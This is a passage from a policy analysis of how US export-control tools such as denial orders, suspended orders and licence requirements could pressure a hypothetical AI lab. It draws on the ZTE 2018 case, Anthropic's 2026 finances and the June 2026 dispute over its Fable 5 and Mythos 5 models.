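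These cases also took far longer than a training run. BIS settled with Seagate about 19 months after the last sale, and with Cadence and Applied Materials more than three and a half years after their last violations. If an official began a penalty case against Larkfield today, the lab might train and retire several models before paying the fine.

### Suspended denial orders

In its settlement with Applied Materials, BIS imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it. BIS will drop the order at the end of the three years if the company has paid the fine on time and delivered its two audit reports, due in July 2027 and July 2028. If the company misses a payment or an audit deadline, BIS may activate a denial order lasting three years from then and may revoke the company's licences.

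The $252.5 million fine was about 1 per cent of the $25.8 billion in revenue Applied Materials reported for 2022. According to BIS's order, the company earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad. A denial order would not have stopped all of those sales, since some of the company's products were not subject to the EAR, but even a few months of lost exports could have cost far more than the fine.

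Activating the suspended order would also be easier than starting a new case. BIS would have to notify the company and show that it had broken a condition, but would not have to prove another export violation or show that one was imminent. Under BIS's procedural rules, the official who decides whether to activate the order also decides what opportunity the company gets to respond. Applied Materials has already waived its right to contest the order's validity. The order could last six times as long as a first temporary denial order.

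The company largely controls whether BIS can carry out this threat, which weakens it. Applied Materials can pay its fine and finish its audits, and a lab with good lawyers would do the same. BIS could not activate the order just because it disliked the company's next product. Even a new export violation would not be enough under the stated conditions, although BIS could respond with a new penalty case or, if more violations were imminent, a temporary denial order.

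The audits could help BIS build that case. They cover all of Applied Materials' exports of chip-making equipment to China that are subject to the EAR, and the company must hand over its records of any actual or potential violation they find. Cadence's audits cover all its exports to any country that are subject to the EAR. A similar audit of Larkfield would show where it had sent its weights, who had read its source code and which customers its security staff had flagged. BIS could use that information in a later case even if Larkfield met every deadline.

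Commerce can bar convicted companies from exporting, so a guilty plea can leave a company in Cadence's position under continuing threat even without a suspended denial order. While on probation, the company would also have to answer to a court for any further violation.

Most of the other terms in recent settlements concern how a company manages its exports. Coastal must train its compliance staff and audit its programme. Applied Materials must continue its compliance training and keep an anonymous hotline for employees. According to BIS (2026), Applied Materials no longer employs the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for its shipments, though the settlement does not list their departure as a condition.

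None of the published terms limits what these companies may develop or make inside the United States. BIS let Applied Materials keep building the same machines in Massachusetts and selling them to customers it could lawfully supply. To use a suspended order against a training run in Texas, BIS would have to persuade Larkfield to accept a limit on its domestic work.

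## How much of an AI company's business is exposed

Larkfield, the imaginary lab, would accept such a limit only if losing its export privileges looked worse. How much that loss would hurt depends on how much it earns from foreign customers, how many of the computers it uses are abroad and how many of its engineers are foreign persons. The best figures for a real frontier lab come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from later amendments.

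Anthropic treats export controls as a business risk. It warned investors in its prospectus that restrictions like those of June 2026 could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises further warnings that new restrictions could last longer or cover more models, and that the company may need authorisation for some deemed exports. Anthropic also said that its compliance measures had not always worked and that it had voluntarily disclosed some violations.

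### Foreign revenue

Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue, or about $1.5 billion, outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on an early version of the company's prospectus. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. If a third of that still came from abroad, foreign customers paid about $5.7 billion that quarter.

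Counting users would give a very different impression. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so at least two-thirds of those users live elsewhere, but many of them pay nothing. Paying customers also vary widely in how much they spend. About 40 million smaller customers provided 26 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, or around $230 each. Losing ten million of them would cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion a year, while its five largest customers brought in about $8.3 billion in nine months.

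A customer's address may also differ from the place where people use the model. An American bank might pay in New York for analysts who work in London, and a Dutch parent company might pay for engineers in Ohio. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Anthropic's models available to more than 470,000 employees in many countries, according to Sacra. Resellers make the figures even harder to interpret. Eastmoney reports that about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, so the company paying Anthropic was often not the one using the model.

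A third is only a rough estimate of the revenue a denial order would put at risk. Larkfield might keep some of that revenue by answering foreign customers' prompts from servers in Texas, which is probably not an export. But it might also lose multinational customers in the US that want one supplier for all their offices.

### Compute at home and abroad

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

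Much of the new capacity will be in the United States. LatestLY reported that the "vast majority" of what Anthropic ordered from Google and the chip designer Broadcom would be there. A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to where its capacity is. Amazon has data centres in many countries, and Nscale, a British company that also supplies Anthropic, could put the chips in Texas.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Larkfield had the same pattern and a third of its customers were foreign, losing them would free at most about a ninth of its capacity. Larkfield could use the freed capacity in the US for training, so an order meant to stop training could give its training team more chips.

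Larkfield would still have to pay for those chips. In the amended filing, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little customers use its services, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice. A lab with these contracts would lose foreign revenue almost at once but could cut costs only slowly.

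### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had less room for such a loss in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If a third of its revenue was also foreign, losing that third for 180 days would have cost about $2.2 billion and made the operating loss for those months about a fifth larger. OpenAI already relied on outside money to cover most of its costs, so a loss of investor confidence could have hurt it far more than the lost sales. Nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, so it would also have needed Microsoft to be patient about payment.

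Google's parent company, Alphabet, has for years earned roughly half its revenue outside the United States, mostly from advertising. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and could pay for training from its other businesses for a long time. But a standard denial order would reach those businesses too, including phones, business software and cloud services. Google would have much more to lose than Larkfield, but its customers and American allies would too, and that might make an official reluctant to issue the order at all.

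### A 180-day order

Suppose Larkfield has Anthropic's finances and BIS issues a temporary denial order against it on 3 February 2027. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Larkfield starts with $210 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sacra, and its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two days before the shares began trading, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had the company selling about 97 per cent of them and existing shareholders the rest. The estimate ignores fees and any other change in cash before February.
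- Foreign customers provide a third of revenue, and Larkfield loses all of it on the first day.
- American revenue stays at its level in the third quarter of 2026.
- Compute payments are half of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, or about $35 billion.
- Other cash costs are $4.5 billion a quarter. This is what remains of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue after subtracting $9.9 billion for compute and its adjusted operating profit of 15 per cent.
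- Larkfield saves nothing. It keeps paying its foreign engineers and any foreign data centres it can no longer use.
- Larkfield neither borrows nor sells shares, and it earns no interest on its cash.

On these assumptions Larkfield loses about $11 billion in foreign revenue and still has $189 billion when the order expires in August. It would have spent $10 billion of its savings even without an order, because its compute payments are rising while the estimate holds revenue flat.

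Assuming no savings is a little pessimistic. Larkfield might save on customer support abroad, and some contracts might excuse it from paying for computers it cannot legally use. But even if it saved $2 billion, roughly the cost of the compute for its foreign customers, the result would hardly change.

### A one-year renewal

BIS could renew the order in August 2027 for another year if it could show a pattern of apparent violations. Larkfield's bills would be much larger in that second year. Sacra reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031. Subtracting the first year's $69.8 billion leaves an average of about $116 billion a year. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise, so using the average for 2027–28 likely overstates Larkfield's bills.

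The last column of the table adds a loss of confidence. In that case, Larkfield loses half of its American revenue from the first day, and suppliers demand six months' payment, $58 billion, in advance.

| Billions of dollars | No order | Order | Order and loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Revenue, first 180 days | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Compute payments | 35 | 35 | 35 |
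| Other costs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Advance payments to suppliers | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| **Cash in August 2027** | **200** | **189** | **119** |
| Revenue, renewal year | 68 | 45 | 23 |
| Compute payments | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Other costs | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Cash in August 2028** | **134** | **100** | **8** |
| Cash runs out at the same rate | August 2030 | September 2029 | August 2028 |

The order would cost Larkfield $34 billion in foreign revenue over eighteen months, about a sixth of its starting cash. If it faced only the order, Larkfield could finance training in Texas for about two and a half years. Most of the fall in its cash comes from compute contracts it signed expecting rapid growth.

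### When investors and lenders withdraw

The estimate already assumes that Larkfield raises no new money, so losing access to new funding would not hurt the company at first. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's $14.8 billion of unused credit, which banks might freeze. The danger in the last column comes from customers and suppliers who stop trusting Larkfield to survive.

The companies that build Larkfield's data centres might be the first to feel the effects. Global Data Center Hub points out that developers can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised them years of payments. If lenders began to doubt a similar promise from Larkfield, some of its future data centres might never open. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone can terminate.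 Cancelling arrangements like these would save Larkfield money but leave it fewer chips for later models. The training run already under way would be less affected.

Short-term computing capacity could disappear sooner. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Larkfield could cancel similar agreements to save cash, but a nervous supplier could also cancel them while Larkfield still needed the machines.

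If Larkfield did run short of money, it would probably cut training before service to American customers. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while a training run only costs money until the model is ready to sell. A severe enough loss of confidence could therefore slow training well before August 2028, even though Larkfield had never agreed to stop.

### Which assumption matters most

The assumption about American revenue affects the result more than any other. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case, where Larkfield has $100 billion left in August 2028.

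| Changed assumption | Cash in August 2028 |
|---|---|
| American revenue doubles from the start | $168 billion |
| Compute payments stay at $70 billion in the renewal year | $146 billion |
| Larkfield keeps half its foreign revenue | $117 billion |
| Foreign customers provide half of revenue | $83 billion |
| American revenue halves from the start | $66 billion |

Doubling is quite plausible for a company like Anthropic. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion. Sacra puts its annualized revenue at $80 billion by the end of October, above the $68 billion in the estimate. If Larkfield's American revenue tripled, to about $134 billion a year, it could cover all its costs in the renewal year without any foreign customers.

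But growth could also stall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss, and the company has told investors to expect slower growth over time. The order itself could make American customers cautious. An official seeking leverage could do about as much damage by frightening Larkfield's American customers as by taking away all its foreign ones, because halving American revenue for eighteen months would cost Larkfield $34 billion, the same as losing the entire third of its revenue that comes from abroad.

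### Whether a rich lab would wait

A lab with Anthropic's money could easily survive one 180-day order and probably a one-year renewal. So the common expectation that a cash-rich lab can outlast an order is right, as long as the lab's American business holds up. A lab that loses money and needs new investment every year, as OpenAI did in 2025, is much less likely to outlast one.

Larkfield might still give in while it had plenty of cash. Its foreign customers would have to find another supplier within days, and some would stay with that supplier. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear, which suggests that customers could easily leave Larkfield but could also return more easily. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, so Larkfield could lose a good deal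 of future growth as well as the $11 billion.

Shareholders would lose money too. If investors valued Larkfield at a trillion dollars, a 5 per cent fall in its share price would cost them $50 billion, more than the foreign revenue lost in eighteen months. But they might not be able to force the company to settle. At Anthropic, a founder-controlled company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Outside investors in a lab with that structure could sell their shares, but they could not easily vote to end a training run.

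### Losing foreign engineers

Money would not replace the engineers whom the order kept away from Larkfield's code, and their number is hard to estimate. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed limits on immigration among its risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026), the company also warned that its public stance on AI policy could lead to visa measures against its employees, but did not say how many were at risk.

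Larkfield would have to cut off visa holders and everyone in its overseas offices, but foreign-born researchers who are now citizens or permanent residents could keep working on the code in San Francisco. Figures on foreign-born researchers would therefore overstate the problem, and figures on visa holders would understate it.

Suppose a training run normally takes six months. For three of those months progress depends on chip speed, and for the other three it depends on staff who prepare data, fix faults and refine the finished model. If a fifth of the staff lose access and the others work at their usual pace, the second part takes 3.75 months instead of three, a delay of about three weeks. If two-fifths lose access, the second part takes five months, a delay of two months. These shares are invented, but they suggest that even a large loss of staff would be more likely to delay a run than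 end it.

The delay could be much longer if the people locked out were hard to replace. Perhaps only three engineers understand the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and two of them are on work visas. The third would not be allowed to show them the code to explain a fault, and a replacement might need months to learn it. Larkfield might also have to pause the run for some days at first while it worked out who could lawfully see which files.

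A long order would do more harm than a short one. Engineers might wait six months for their access to return, but after a year many would probably take jobs at rival labs. Larkfield would then have lost them even if BIS let the order expire. The run already under way might finish with little trouble because its design is settled, but the next one would have to start without the people who had planned it.

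AI may be weakening this part of the threat. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating research progress, Rijo reports. A model running in Texas is not a foreign person, so Larkfield could let it read all the code and take over some of the missing engineers' work. The American staff would still have to check what it did.

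## Two cases of pressure: ZTE in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Larkfield, the imaginary lab, probably has enough cash to outlast a denial order, but the order could still stop most of its business. ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, also had enough cash in May 2018, but a denial order had stopped most of its business within weeks. Anthropic faced a milder measure in June 2026, a licence requirement on two of its models, and withdrew both worldwide the same evening. BIS has apparently never issued a denial order against an American frontier lab, so these two cases are the nearest evidence of how such a lab might respond.

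### ZTE's first settlement

From 2010 to 2016, ZTE supplied Iranian telephone networks with American equipment in breach of the US embargo, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). ZTE also shipped controlled items to North Korea 283 times. While BIS was investigating, a team of 13 ZTE employees destroyed records of the Iranian business and deleted their emails every night.

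In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion to three federal departments. BIS's share was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million. BIS also imposed a suspended seven-year denial order. The conditions were much broader than those Applied Materials accepted in 2026. ZTE had to deliver six audit reports, commit no further export violations and answer BIS's questions truthfully.

ZTE had told the government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees for their part in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked what had happened to these employees. ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. All but one of the employees had also received their 2016 bonuses, according to BIS's order in the Federal Register.

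On 13 March BIS told ZTE that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. Three days later ZTE asked BIS to wait for an internal investigation, and argued that it would have been irrational to risk a sanction that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid cutting some bonuses. On 15 April, without waiting, BIS's acting assistant secretary for export enforcement, Richard Majauskas, activated the denial order for the full seven years. He considered collecting the suspended $300 million, but reasoned that ZTE had already paid $892 million without becoming truthful, so a smaller sum was unlikely to reform it.

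BIS ended ZTE's export privileges 33 days after its first notice. A lab that signed a settlement like ZTE's could lose its export privileges over a false statement about staff bonuses.

### How the order stopped ZTE

In a statement, ZTE (2018) protested that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and trained over 65,000 employees. On 6 May it announced that it had asked Commerce to suspend the ban (Chan, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*, 2018). Three days later, 24 days after the order, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its "major operating activities" had ceased but that it still had sufficient cash (ZTE, *Inside Information Announcement*, 2018).

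ZTE could not make its products without components from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and its stock of them had run out, Fortune (2018) reported. Its fibre-optic networks relied on American components, and its phones used American chips and the Android operating system, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018).

ZTE is based in Shenzhen, so American suppliers had to export the parts they sold it. The order forbade those exports, in nearly the same wording as today's standard terms. ZTE could not make phones without those parts, so BIS did not need to forbid production.

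The same wording would mostly not affect Larkfield's supplies in Texas, because buying them involves no export. Larkfield depends on exports mainly because it sells abroad. A company that loses customers uses up its savings over months or years, but one that cannot get parts has to stop when its stock runs out.

A foreign AI lab would be in a position much more like ZTE's. If a French company trained its models in France on American chips, a denial order could stop it from getting new servers and many repairs.

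### Trump's intervention and the terms of release

On 13 May, four weeks after the order, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. He said China had lost too many jobs and added, "Commerce Department has been instructed to get it done!" (Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). Kevin Wolf, who had launched the case against ZTE as an assistant secretary under President Obama, said he was "speechless", according to Fortune. China had meanwhile restarted a stalled review of Qualcomm's bid for another chip company, although it was unclear whether this was connected to Trump's announcement.

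The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a new settlement on 8 June. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and BIS ended the denial order on 13 July, according to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The order had lasted 89 days. The two settlements together cost ZTE $2.29 billion, according to RCR Wireless's *Commerce Department confirms terms of ZTE deal*.

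ZTE also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to keep a compliance team chosen by and answerable to BIS, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). BIS imposed another suspended denial order for the same ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told CNBC, according to Fortune (2018).

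BIS got much more from ZTE than it later got from Seagate, Cadence or Applied Materials, including some influence over how the Shenzhen company was run. That is encouraging for an official who hopes to use export penalties to influence a company's domestic decisions, although the new management and the monitors were a response to the dishonesty that had led to the order. The published terms did not restrict ZTE's research or require it to stop making any product.

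It is also hard to tell how much of the outcome came from ZTE's concessions. The president had told Commerce to find a solution before the department announced any terms, while he was negotiating with China over trade. If he had stayed out, BIS might have demanded more, or kept the order in force and let ZTE fail. Larkfield could not count on a foreign government to bargain for it, but its investors and customers would call the White House.

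### Before the June 2026 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a further quarrel over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close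 to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

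### From the letter to the lifting of the requirement

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new release. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. The models were still up when the deadline passed.

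Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence to export either model anywhere or release it to a foreign person, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

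Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attach the ninety-minute deadline to the letter itself. The Axios account is more detailed and is probably right, since Anthropic has said the letter took effect immediately. So the company ignored a deadline that had no apparent legal force, then complied within five hours of receiving a written requirement backed by penalties.

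Lutnick did not order Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable them for every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export law to take the models away from everyone. That is plausible, because officials had demanded a few hours earlier that the models be withdrawn from everyone.

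The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though they and the company's customers could still use its older models.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. David Sacks, who advises the president, had written that the problem "should be easily resolved". But Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on one.

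On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the requirement. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The approved list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). But Axios reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed. Read literally, the two letters let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which was the same model with stronger safeguards.

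Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been offline for 18 days, by Spencer Fane's count. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is an odd word for lifting an export control, since American companies do not need Commerce's approval to sell a model to other Americans.

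### The government's account and Anthropic's

Both sides agree that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and that Anthropic kept it available until the letter came. They disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to fix the weakness.

Sacks said the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei would do neither. He said the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports a White House official as saying that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that Bessent had told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". Another official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls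 on latest AI models*.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and wanted the model gone in ninety minutes. Another source, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, said that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Axios reported only that officials had known about the release and had not objected.

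These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The White House official also said that Amodei had asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw the model. Amodei could reasonably have seen this as the start of a conversation, while officials in a hurry could have heard it as a refusal.

The published evidence suggests that the weakness was minor. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and found they could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards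 and found them extraordinarily strong. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, but the government has apparently not published a technical case.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which may have been another reason for acting. That concern would explain a limit on foreign access much better than the weakness in Fable 5, since an American criminal could exploit the weakness just as easily as a foreign one. Transformer quotes an official as wanting the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. If officials wanted a temporary lockdown, the letter roughly achieved it.

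Critics also suspected a political motive. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the control, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities. An official told Axios that other models were not yet as capable as Mythos.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic's clearest concession was to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. It also wrongly flags ordinary programming requests more often, which made the product slightly less useful to customers.

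According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing.

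Anthropic's own list was longer. The company offered government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models before release and quick warnings about serious weaknesses. It would also set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much of this resulted from the letter.

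The compute allocation could have left Anthropic with less capacity for its own training, but the company did not say how large the allocation would be. The promises about future models covered testing and release. Anthropic did not agree to train smaller models or to delay starting its next one.

The government also settled for less than it had apparently wanted, accepting a filter for one technique and a set of promises. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

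Anthropic had good reasons to make a deal. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public, so an open-ended dispute with the government would have been a serious problem. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, although one of its customers did sue. The firm suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating.

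HSF Kramer also reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can now reliably distinguish foreign users from Americans, it could respond to another such letter by cutting off only the foreign users. It would then keep its American revenue, and the government would have less leverage than it had in June.

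### Whether training slowed

Lutnick's letter did not restrict training. The published accounts of the dispute do not report that Anthropic paused or slowed a training run, and the only training Anthropic mentions in *Redeploying Fable 5* is for the new classifier.

The letter could still have caused some delay. Foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those who relied on the new models to write code would have had to use older ones. The people who built the classifier or travelled to Washington might otherwise have worked on the next model. These effects could have been trivial or could have delayed the company by a week or two.

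Anthropic was evidently still developing new models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published results for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Without the company's original schedule, outsiders cannot tell whether these models came out later than planned.

### Comparing the two cases

A denial order against Larkfield would combine the instrument that BIS used on ZTE with something like Anthropic's business.

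| | ZTE, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A suspended denial order that BIS activated | A licence requirement in an is-informed letter |
| Dependence | Parts exported from the United States | Foreign users and staff whom it could not separate from Americans |
| Speed | Main operations stopped within 24 days | Both models offline within five hours |
| Time until release | 89 days | 18 days |
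| Concession | $1 billion paid, $400 million in escrow, new leadership, monitors chosen by BIS | A new safety filter, earlier government access to models, cooperation on releases |
| Effect on core operations | Most of them stopped | Two models withdrawn, others still on sale, no reported effect on training |

Anthropic reacted much faster than ZTE, but this does not mean it was under more pressure. ZTE stopped because it could no longer make its products. Anthropic chose to switch off two models to avoid breaking the law, but it kept selling its others and could switch the two back on as soon as Lutnick allowed it.

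A denial order would hurt Larkfield much more than the June letter hurt Anthropic, because it would stop exports of all the lab's models, not just the newest two. Judging from Anthropic's behaviour, Larkfield would open talks within a day or two and offer a lot to get the order lifted.

But Anthropic's concessions were minor compared with giving up a training run. The new filter annoyed some programmers, and much of the promised cooperation suited Anthropic, which had already called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. ZTE made far more painful concessions, but only after it had stopped making its main products. A denial order would not halt Larkfield's main business, because the company could keep training in Texas and selling to Americans while it negotiated.

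## Challenging an order in court

While it negotiated, Larkfield, the imaginary lab, could also challenge the order through a quick appeal inside the Commerce Department or a lawsuit in federal court. Neither would automatically suspend the order, and ECRA rules out most of the arguments companies normally use against a federal agency.

### The appeal inside the Commerce Department

The eCFR rule on temporary denials lets a company appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who works for a federal agency (in these cases the Coast Guard) and not for the courts. The company can argue only that the evidence does not support BIS's finding that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. BIS has seven days to reply, and the judge normally holds no hearing. Within ten working days of the appeal, the judge sends a recommendation to the Under Secretary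 who heads BIS. The Under Secretary then has five working days to accept, change or reject it.

If Larkfield appealed on 10 February 2027, a week after BIS issued the order, the judge's recommendation would be due on 25 February and the final decision around 4 March. By then, Larkfield would have spent 29 days under the order.

The judge offers an outside view, but the Under Secretary, who is the superior of the official who signed the order, makes the final decision. To uphold the order, the Under Secretary needs only "reason to believe" that it is required to prevent an imminent violation, which is a low standard. Still, the appeal is well suited to one of Larkfield's best arguments, which is that a plan to keep answering foreign prompts is not an imminent violation if answering them is not an export. Larkfield would have to go to court with most complaints about BIS's motives or the lack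 of a hearing.

A company also has to appeal while the order is still in force. Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman whose appeal BIS dismissed in 2026, had appealed almost three years after his order expired, saying he had new evidence from the Belgian government. According to the decision in the Federal Register, the judge found that he could not affirm, modify or vacate an order that no longer existed. Even if BIS had been wrong and the order had still been in force, the judge could not have made BIS hand over documents, pay De Geetere's legal costs or publish a correction. BIS could therefore end an awkward appeal by letting the order lapse. Larkfield could then export again, but it would not get a ruling on whether it had done anything wrong.

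The case also shows how the deadlines can slip. De Geetere filed on 11 February, but the judge's office could not process the appeal until Congress restored funding to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard. The judge received the case on 6 May, and the final decision came on 26 May, 104 days after the filing. A delay that long would last for more than half of a 180-day order.

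### What ECRA leaves to the courts

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set the decision aside if the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave a reason that contradicts its own evidence. But ECRA exempts Commerce's export-control functions from the APA's main provisions on agency procedure and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821), so Larkfield could not overturn a denial order just by showing that BIS had reasoned badly.

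A company could still claim that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA or violated the Constitution. Courts do not read a law as barring constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so, and ECRA does not mention them.

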